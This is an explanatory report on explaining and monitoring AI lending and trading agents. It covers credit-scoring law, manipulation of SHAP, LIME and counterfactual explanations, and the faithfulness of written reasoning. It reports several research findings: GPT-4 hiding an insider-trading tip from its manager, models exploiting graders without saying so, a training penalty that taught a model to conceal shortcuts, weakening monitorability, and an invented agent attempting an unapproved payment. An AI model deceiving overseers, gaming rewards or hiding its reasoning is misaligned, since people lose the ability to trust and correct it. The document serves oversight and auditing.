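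This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and concerns automated decisions about people, so it probably wouldn't help a bakery that is a limited company. It is also harder to invoke when a loan officer really makes the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the firm that used a high-risk system, covering the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision has to be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a baker could use this right if a loan officer refused them a loan based on a credit score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it doesn't cover fraud scores,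 which the Act excludes from its high-risk category for credit.

It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. The amendment that postponed the duties for credit scoring to December 2027 covers only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

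### How the explanations go wrong

All these laws assume that the lender can find out why its model gave a score. Correlated inputs often make this difficult. Suppose every applicant with late payments also has a collections notice on file and a lower credit-bureau rating. One model takes 60 points off for late payments and doesn't use the other two inputs. A second takes 20 points off for each of the three. Every real applicant gets the same score from both models, but the Shapley shares differ. With the first model, the bakery's letter lists late payments first, at 60 points. With the second, it lists the short trading history first, at 25 points, followed by the three correlated inputs at 20 points each. A reader of the second letter would think the main problem was that the business is young.

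Correlated inputs also distort the calculation, because the method scores combinations that never occur, such as an applicant with no late payments and a collections notice for late payments. The model was trained on no such applicants, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary, but they are still included in the average. Grouping related inputs into blocks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* keeps related fields in the same block but doesn't check whether combinations across blocks are plausible.

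Different explanation methods can give different answers about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools, and 21 said they had run into such conflicts. There is no agreed way to settle them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that no universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses a further problem, which is that the criteria researchers use to judge faithfulness also conflict.

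A firm can also make a discriminatory model look harmless. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a way to do this. Both methods test a model on altered copies of real cases, which tend to look unlike real people. The researchers built a model with a detector that separated real-looking cases from artificial-looking ones. The model used race or gender to decide the first kind and an unrelated input to decide the second. Because most of the cases LIME and SHAP tested looked artificial, they often reported the unrelated input as the main driver.

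Counterfactuals are vulnerable too. The following year, in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, members of the same team trained models that appeared to offer different groups equally easy routes to approval. After a slight alteration to their data, applicants from some groups could gain approval with changes up to 20 times smaller than before. An auditor who checked only the original data would have seen equal treatment.

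These attacks need a dishonest developer, and an examiner who can read the model's code should be able to find the detector. An examiner who can only send in test cases would have more trouble finding it. In later work, Bordt and colleagues (2022), whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, make a broader objection that doesn't depend on hidden code. They argue that explanations added afterwards fail whenever the two sides have opposing interests, because these explanations are ambiguous and open to manipulation and can't supply a single true reason. A lender and a refused borrower have opposing interests. The lender picks the method, the reference group and the wording, so it could choose the least embarrassing combination without making any false calculations.

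None of this gives a failure rate for the letters lenders actually send. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the known limits but don't say how often these problems occur, and outsiders can't estimate that without access to the lenders' models.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Fraud review is a good test of explanation tools because analysts must decide whether to block a payment, and it often becomes clear later whether they were right. *How can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method recovered some of the lost accuracy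 but not all.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions. Because two such similar studies disagree, there is reason to distrust any firm's claim that its explanation tool helps reviewers, unless the firm has tested the tool on its own staff and cases.

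Showing people how a model works doesn't always help them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

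For the bakery's original application, which contained the doubled revenue figure, a chart of Shapley shares would have shown the officer that healthy cash flow raised the score. The chart would have been faithful to the model, but it would have made the wrong figure look like good news.

### Compensating controls and simpler models

Supervisors accept that explanation methods are imperfect and ask firms to add other checks. The FSB draft recommends "triangulation", which means using two or more methods together. Agreement between SHAP and LIME is only modest reassurance, though, because both test the model on artificial cases and the same manipulation can defeat both. It is better to pair an attribution with a counterfactual, because anyone can verify the counterfactual by entering the changed application and looking at the score.

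The FSB draft lists controls that can compensate when a model's explanations remain weak. Firms can limit the model's uses, run it alongside a rival model, feed it extreme inputs, control its data more tightly, test it more before use and have people examine its output more closely. If the risk still exceeds the firm's tolerance, the draft says the firm should consider a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

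One example in the draft combines several of these. A retail lender wants to replace its older model with one that uses hundreds of inputs and performs somewhat better. Its consumer compliance experts find inputs that correlate with protected characteristics, and the lender drops those inputs. The lender then sets higher standards for the new model's performance, monitors it often, adds explanation tools and keeps the old model running for comparison.

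Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could permit a complex model that narrowly misses the usual standard of explanation, provided that it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and be ready to stop using it quickly. For models that set a bank's minimum capital, supervisors could limit the types of loan covered or set a stricter floor on the results.

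These controls protect the lender and the financial system better than they protect the bakery. Comparing two models can show that the new one predicts defaults well across thousands of loans, but not why the lender refused the bakery's owner. Regulation B gives her a right to the specific reasons, so a lender that can't identify them has a legal problem even if it monitors the model more closely.

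A fraud score may need less explanation than a credit score, at least when it only sends a payment to an analyst. The customer mainly needs the payment to go through, and a detailed explanation could teach a thief what to avoid. The FSB draft accepts limited explainability in some fraud detection in return for better predictions, but suggests that credit decisions and insurance underwriting may need more.

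Third-party models are even harder to explain. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. American and Japanese supervisors let firms adapt their testing to what they can find out about the model, but the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

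A lender can instead use a model that needs no separate explanation. In an additive model, the Shapley calculation is simple because each input changes the score by the same number of points, whatever order the inputs are switched in. Each input's share is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference points. The lender still has to choose a reference group and deal with correlated inputs, but it no longer has to wonder whether the explanation matches the model.

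*AI can be both accurate and transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) compared readable models with complex ones on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on almost 70% of them. The usual objection to readable models, that they predict less well, held on the rest. A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and it also means that fewer people who would have repaid are turned away.

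The gain has to be real, however. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing one. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and its training data didn't represent the conditions it would face, so the bank kept the old model.

Simple models have limits too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a tree with two hundred branches is too complicated to follow in practice. Even so, a lender like the invented firm should start with an additive model of perhaps a dozen inputs and switch to a complex one only if it performs clearly better on the lender's own past loans. A small improvement would not justify the added risk of error in every refusal letter.

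## Using an agent's written reasoning as an explanation

Feature attribution works less well for a run of the loan agent than for a credit score. A run has no fixed list of inputs, because the agent decides what to look up and each result affects what it looks up next. If an attribution tool removed the bakery's March bank statement to measure how much it mattered, the agent might request the statement, query the credit bureau again or refer the file to a person. The tool would then be comparing two different runs.

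Researchers can still apply attribution to one step at a time. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 450 tasks that each required a single next action. They split the material for each task into eight pieces, such as the user's request, a trusted record and an untrusted note, and scored the correct action with every combination of pieces present or absent, which takes 2⁸ = 256 prompts per task. If the bakery's run involved twelve decisions of this size, the method would require 3,072 prompts and produce twelve separate explanations, none of which would show how a revenue figure misread at an early step affected the payment.

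Attribution also can't show whether the agent was allowed to use what influenced it. Liao and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that conflicted with the correct action and changing only the label on its source. The statement lowered the models' support for the correct action by 2.08 on the study's scale when labelled as trusted, and by 1.10 when labelled as untrusted. The models discounted the untrusted source by about half when they should have ignored it. Changing the label changed the action in only 5.4% of these cases. The study used open models and deliberately difficult tasks, so a lender can't use these figures to estimate its own error rate.

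Under Han's stricter standard, an explanation must link the final action to the inputs, tool results and rules that the agent actually used. A log of tool calls includes the inputs and results but not why the agent went from one to the next. Firms log the agent's written reasoning to fill that gap. It costs almost nothing to collect, covers the whole run and is readable by a loan officer, but these advantages don't ensure that it is accurate.

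### Reasoning, summaries and later accounts

An agent can produce three texts that all look like explanations of the same decision. The examples here are invented.

| Text | When the model writes it | What it might contain for the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before the agent acts | "Revenue of $31,400 covers the debts. Five years keeps repayments near $1,000 a month." |
| Summary for the user | When the agent presents its result | "We can offer five years because your cash flow is healthy." |
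| Later account | When somebody asks, perhaps months afterwards | "I chose five years because the bakery had repaid three earlier loans." |

An agent's written reasoning can affect its decision because a language model reads its own earlier text as it writes each new word. A figure that it works out in the reasoning can therefore feed into the terms it offers. The summary can't have affected the decision because the model writes it afterwards, for a reader who wants something short and polite.

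The later account is the weakest of the three. The model has no memory of the run, so it reads the file and writes a likely explanation, as a new employee would. In the example, the three earlier loans are in the file and make a good reason, but they played no part in the original reasoning. Even an account given seconds later can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying the one, the standard school method. Its internal activity showed that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

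A lender that uses an outside provider's model may receive only the provider's summary of the model's reasoning. The log should therefore label each text by type, because an auditor may otherwise mistake the summary for the reasoning itself.

### The trading agent that hid a tip

An early experiment in finance showed how much these texts can differ. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of trading at an invented firm. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) describe the simulation in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. The agent could look up market data, place orders, exchange messages with colleagues and write out its reasoning in a private space.

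The researchers then put the agent under pressure. A manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and the agent's own searches for good trades failed. Another trader passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

GPT-4 traded on the merger tip in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason from its manager and cited something like market trends instead. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance, it usually denied it. But in the private reasoning Apollo published as an example, it described the tip as insider information and decided not to reveal it.

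A compliance officer who saw only the agent's messages to its manager would probably have accepted the trade. The agent's private reasoning would have exposed it, and so would an ordinary action log, which would have shown the order coming straight after the tip.

The rates are of little use now, because Apollo designed the scenario to tempt the model and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the behaviour has not disappeared. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, includes attempts to cover up disallowed actions among recent incidents involving Claude and other AI systems. A bank can't assume that a newer model would be as frank in its reasoning as GPT-4 was.

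### How researchers test faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, a researcher runs a case, changes an input that should matter and runs it again. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the new reasoning mentions that input. The usual score is

faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the input ÷ all changed answers

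Suppose the invented lender adds the note "the branch manager likes this applicant" to 100 files. The agent's decision changes in 30 of them, and its reasoning mentions the note in 12 of those 30, so the score is 40%. The other 70 files don't count, because there is no sign that the note affected them. Some of the 30 decisions might have changed without the note. The agents in Khatchadourian's tests departed from their most common decision in about one run in twenty, so the lender would have to run both versions of each file several times.

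The lender can also test a reason the agent gives by changing the facts it depends on. If the agent wrote that it chose a five-year term to keep repayments near $1,000 a month, a tester can halve the loan amount and see whether the agent chooses a shorter term. If it never does, the stated reason probably had little effect on its choice.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of the test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One method rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the experiments, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

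Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Later "reasoning models" learned in training to work through a problem at length before answering, which might have made their written reasoning more faithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A bank would want to know if a model had used some of these hints, such as a message claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

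Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a flawed grader, which rewarded wrong answers that followed a planted clue. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases. In most of the tasks, they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### What newer models leave out

There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be faithful on difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task is hard enough, a model needs the written text as working memory, so the important steps have to appear in it. The paper recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods and warns that the usefulness of this monitoring may be fragile.

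The argument applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested new models and found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected.

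A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may not do so, and these results don't show how often current models omit what influenced them. But a bakery's loan application is easy for a leading model, which could settle on the terms without any written working. The reasoning in the log might then be closer to a summary.

Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A lender could therefore choose a model that is unusually good at controlling its reasoning and find out only later.

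### How a penalty taught a model to keep quiet

Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

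If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An engineer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the training was working.

The run was small, and no production model came out of it. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

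A lender could repeat the mistake when fine-tuning an existing model. Suppose its compliance team marks down any run in which the agent's reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, and its engineers use those marks to fine-tune the agent. The agent may stop using the neighbourhood, or it may only stop mentioning it. The team should grade only the decisions. A lender that rents its model can't control how the provider trained it, but it can ask whether the provider penalised or rewarded the model's reasoning.

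### Reading a model's internal activity

Since a model can leave things out of its text, an alternative is to look inside the model. While a language model works, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't understand by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that translates activations into ordinary language.

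The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other estimates the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is close, so a description that leaves out important information earns a lower reward.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although it hadn't written this. They then confirmed the findings with other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description can be fluent and partly wrong, the same problem that auditors have with written reasoning.

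Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this type in production, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank has less reason than Anthropic to rely on them because it knows less about the model.

Most lenders couldn't use such a tool anyway, because a provider that rents out a model doesn't normally share its activations. A lender that runs an open model can access them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the tool for several popular open models. The lender wouldn't have to store the activations. If it kept the model and the full text of the bakery's run, it could feed the text through the model again fourteen months later and compute them almost exactly.

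### Checking the reasoning against the record

For now, the practical way to test an agent's reasoning is to compare it with the rest of the log. For example, an auditor might check four sentences (again invented) from the bakery's run.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The bureau lists $22,000 of existing debt." | The credit bureau's reply | Correct |
| "Monthly revenue is $31,400." | The bank statements | Wrong, since the true figure is $15,700 |
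| "I will wait for approval before I pay." | The payment system's entries | Contradicted, since the agent tried to pay at 09:14 and the system blocked it |
| "I chose five years to keep repayments low." | Nothing in the log | Unconfirmed |

The revenue figure is wrong, but the reasoning correctly shows that the agent relied on $31,400, which tells the auditor where to look next. The sentence about approval is more serious, because an auditor who read only the reasoning would have praised the agent for its caution. The log can't show whether sentences about motive, like the last one, are true. To test them, a lender has to rerun the case with changed inputs while it still has the model.

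If an agent's written reasoning includes an admission that something improper influenced it, the run deserves an immediate investigation. For example, if the agent wrote that it was following an instruction in the applicant's bank statement, the auditor would know to search the statement for one. The absence of an admission is much less informative. Suppose improper material influences 10% of runs and the agent mentions it in a quarter of those, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used. Out of 1,000 runs, 25 contain an admission and 975 don't, but 75 of those 975 were also influenced. Finding no admission therefore lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that a run was influenced only from 10% to 7.7%.

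This limits what a lender can put in a refusal letter. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for refusing credit, and an agent's reasoning may omit one of them or include a reason that made no difference. A safer approach is to have the agent choose reasons from a fixed list and have separate software check each one against the file and the lending policy before it permits a refusal. If the agent selects "insufficient cash flow", the software compares the bakery's cash flow with the policy's minimum and sends the file to a loan officer if the bakery meets it. The lender can then check the reason in the letter by applying the same rule again, without relying on what the agent wrote.

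## Detecting abnormal behaviour and stopping an agent

Anomaly detection works while the agent is running, so the lender may still have time to prevent a bad payment. An auditor who opens the bakery's file in month fourteen can only explain the payment afterwards.

### What to watch

The lender first has to decide what to measure. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the software watches | An ordinary day | A reason to investigate |
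|---|---|---|
| Tools and records | A dozen queries per application, all about the applicant | Four hundred queries, or another customer's tax return |
| Amounts | An average of $12,000 for small loans | Forty loans between $24,500 and $25,000 |
| Rate | 150 payments an hour | 600 payments an hour |
| Repeated attempts | One blocked payment per large loan, then an approval | A blocked payment of $26,000, then one of $24,900 to the same firm |
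| Refusals | Other systems reject 1% of the agent's requests | They reject 10% |
| Overrides | Loan officers change 8% of the agent's proposals | They change 30%, or none |
| Mix of decisions | The agent approves 60% of applications | It approves 63% for a week |

Monitoring has to cover blocked attempts as well as completed actions. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. The sent email alone doesn't show whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around a rule. Likewise, the $24,900 payment in the table needs no approval, and it looks harmless unless the software also recorded the blocked attempt before it.

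How often officers override an agent can reveal problems with the agent as well as rubber-stamping by the officers. The FSB draft advises firms to investigate frequent overrides, which suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Rules, baselines and second models

A fixed rule compares an action with a preset limit, such as "no payment above $25,000 without approval". It catches every breach it covers almost instantly, and anyone can see why it raised an alert. But it misses anything the rule doesn't cover, such as the bakery's doubled revenue, and an applicant who knows the limit can avoid an alert by asking for $24,900.

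A statistical baseline describes the agent's normal behaviour in past runs. It can flag a change that nobody thought to forbid, but it also flags harmless changes. In Khatchadourian's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra used its tools in a different order from its most common one in about three runs out of ten, even on the same case, so a detector that flagged every unusual order would give reviewers too many alerts to check. A baseline also misses faults that were already common when the lender collected the data. For example, if the document agent has always counted internal transfers as income, the baseline will treat the inflated revenue as normal.

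A second language model can read the run and judge whether each step makes sense. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives such a model a checklist, which includes steps that treat an error as a success, contradict the agent's earlier plan, or repeat a failed action when nothing has changed. The model might detect that the bakery's statements don't support a monthly revenue of $31,400, but only if it reads the statements as well as the document agent's answer. This check adds at least one model call to every run, and an instruction hidden in a bank statement can mislead the second model as easily as it can mislead the agent.

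### A control chart for the approval rate

Suppose a provider updates the language model and the invented lender's agent becomes slightly more generous. No single loan looks wrong. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which factories use to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment, can reveal the change. Each day the software calculates

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

where xₜ is today's approval rate, zₜ is the new average, zₜ₋₁ is yesterday's average and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's rate makes up 20% of the average, yesterday's 16% and the previous day's 12.8%. The software raises an alert if zₜ leaves the range

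μ ± Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

Here μ is the long-run approval rate, σ is the standard deviation of the daily rate (the typical size of its ups and downs) and t is the number of days since the chart began. L sets how far the average may move from μ and is often 3. The term in square brackets narrows the limits in the first days and then approaches 1.

The agent's long-run rate is 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. (With 2,000 applications a day, chance alone would produce about 1.1 points, and the rest comes from changes in who applies.) After a few weeks, the square root settles at √(0.2/1.8), or one third, so the limits are 60 ± 3 × 1.5 × ⅓, or 58.5% and 61.5%.

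| Day after the update | Approval rate | EWMA | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | No |
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.4% | No |
| 2 | 63.0% | 60.9% | No |
| 3 | 61.5% | 61.0% | No |
| 4 | 64.0% | 61.6% | Yes |

A simpler chart that tests each day separately, with limits three standard deviations from the mean (55.5% and 64.5%), would raise no alert on any of these days. The EWMA raises one on day four, after the agent has approved 210 more loans than usual.

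The chart can't show why the rate rose. An advertising campaign that attracted stronger applicants would produce the same line as a model that approves applications more readily. The chart also can't reveal individual bad runs, because four faulty decisions out of 2,000 move the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Opposite changes can cancel out, for example if the agent approves more restaurants and fewer builders. Separate charts for each type of business would help, but they add false alarms. If the daily rates are independent and follow a bell curve, one chart with these settings gives a false alarm less than once in 500 days, while twenty give about one a month.

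Drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour or in the data it receives. A lender that recalculates μ every month from its latest decisions will slowly come to treat drift as normal. It should keep the value from when it tested the agent, and change it only when somebody has found a good reason for the new rate.

The outcomes of an agent's decisions matter as well as their frequency. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a drift monitor that tracks the covariance between a trading strategy's decisions and the costs it faces. This puts an upper bound on how much the strategy's results depend on information about costs. A firm can run the monitor on its own records without access to the model's weights, which is useful when a vendor changes a model and every component still appears to work. Aldridge and Krawciw demonstrated the monitor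 only on synthetic data, so its false-alarm rate on a real trading desk is unknown.

### Why most alerts are false

Assume that 4 of the day's 2,000 runs are faulty. A detector catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, which seems accurate. The expected number of alerts is

0.90 × 4 + 0.02 × 1,996 = 3.6 + 39.9 = 43.5

Reviewers therefore receive about 44 alerts a day, and only about 8% of them (3.6 out of 43.5) are real. Most are false because sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of sound runs produces most of the alerts. Catching every faulty run would raise the share of real alerts only to 9%, while cutting the false flags from 2% to 0.2% of sound runs would raise it to 47%.

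Most detectors score each run, and the lender chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. These figures are invented and based on a review time of ten minutes per alert.

| Threshold | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.2% | 6 | 33% | 1 hour |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 44 | 8% | 7 hours |
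| Low | 98% | 10% | 204 | 2% | 34 hours |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds 160 alerts a day and catches one more faulty run about every three days. That is about 500 extra alerts, or 83 hours of work, for each extra faulty run caught. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the lender pays about $5,000 to find each one. This is worthwhile if the typical fault is a $20,000 loan to a firm that can't repay, but not if it is a wrong date on a letter. These figures hold only if reviewers stay attentive when 98% of the alerts are false.

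A lender can raise the share of alerts that are real by using simple rules to choose which runs the detector checks. If the rules pick out 100 unusual runs that contain three of the four faulty ones, the same detector raises fewer than five alerts, and 58% of them are real. But the lender catches 2.7 faults a day instead of 3.6. The 58% is also optimistic, because the detector would probably flag more than 2% of the sound runs in this unusual group.

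### What tests of detectors have found

Most published tests use agents for customer service, office work or coding, so a lender can't assume its own agents will have the same error rates. The tests do show which kinds of fault are hard to detect.

One kind of abnormal behaviour is false success, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but hasn't. For example, a lender's agent might tell a bakery that its money is on the way after the payment has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures.

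Advani then tested whether language models could spot these cases, measuring their performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best model judge reached only 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. On a separate set of tasks in personal apps, where the detectors saw only the agent's tool calls, the model judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95.

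The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, and such messages are common in false successes. Stronger judges might do better, since the models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers, however, are trained on labelled failures, and a lender with a new agent has few of them.

A lender needs neither for this fault, because a fixed rule can compare what the agent told the customer with the payment system's record of whether the money moved. Advani's results give some support for independent checks. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail. But the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests before drawing a causal conclusion.

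Naming the type of fault is harder than noticing that something went wrong. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, to produce 250 faulty runs alongside 25 sound ones. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the fault type correctly in 24.8% of cases. No model got both the type and the location right in more than 22% of cases.

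The models almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail, which is a request that a check should have blocked but let through. Giving them a fault-free run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults but not with this one. A lender shouldn't rely on a model to catch bypassed guardrails, because one could be a $48,000 payment made without approval. If the records are complete, a program that matches payments against approvals will find every such payment.

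Other researchers have tested whether a model can find the step where a failed run first went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the benchmark behind the 14.2% figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite. It compared three ways for a model to read the log under different test conditions.

| How the model reads the log | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
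| All at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| One step at a time | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| By repeatedly halving the log | 30–52% | 7–24% |

In early results, reading everything at once gives the model enough context to work out which agent was at fault, but the model struggles to find the exact step in a long text. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, reports that giving a model a list of known failure types improved its accuracy by about 15% on another benchmark.

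The survey also distinguishes detecting anomalies from finding their root cause. In its example, one agent changes a data format and two others then fail. A detector therefore flags all three agents, although only the format change needs fixing. In the bakery's run, the first error was the document agent's revenue figure in entry 3. The scoring request in entry 5 was wrong only because it used that figure.

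Published accuracy figures also depend on how answers are scored. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times in a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a version of step accuracy that accepts answers within a fixed distance of the true step. With a tolerance of one, a model that identified the credit-bureau query in entry 4 of the bakery's run as the error would count as correct, although that query worked and came from a different agent.

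Detecting a fault helps only if someone or something acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help label them. The systems detected a fault in about a third of the runs, but never responded in a way that removed the error. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have justified stopping. The controls that would have helped most include reading the evidence the agent ignored and checking its beliefs against the outside world.

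### The limits that trading firms must set

Trading firms had to deal with fast, faulty software long before lenders used agents. The rules they follow are a good model because they require automatic limits as well as alerts. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. In the EU, RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The table draws on both and adds invented equivalents for the lender.

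| Requirement for trading firms | Source | Equivalent for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit | Rule 15c3-5 | Block all payments once the day's small loans reach $15 million |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Rule 15c3-5 | Refuse a second payment on the same application |
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it | RTS 6 | Pause the agent after 200 payments in an hour |
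| Raise real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | RTS 6 | Alert an operator while the transfer is still pending |
| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | RTS 6 | Cancel every payment that the bank hasn't yet made |

Rule 15c3-5 generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of these limits. For a lender, this means putting the limits in its own payment system instead of in the agent's instructions or the vendor's software. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm sent each order, because otherwise it can't cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling all of the firm's orders.

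Some limits give a firm little protection. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings that FINRA still finds at brokers, such as limits that make no sense for the firm's business and procedures that don't ensure temporary increases are reversed. Some firms rely on several controls without considering their combined effect. A lender could make that mistake by giving each of five agents a daily limit of $15 million when it could afford the losses from only one going out of control.

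### Knight Capital

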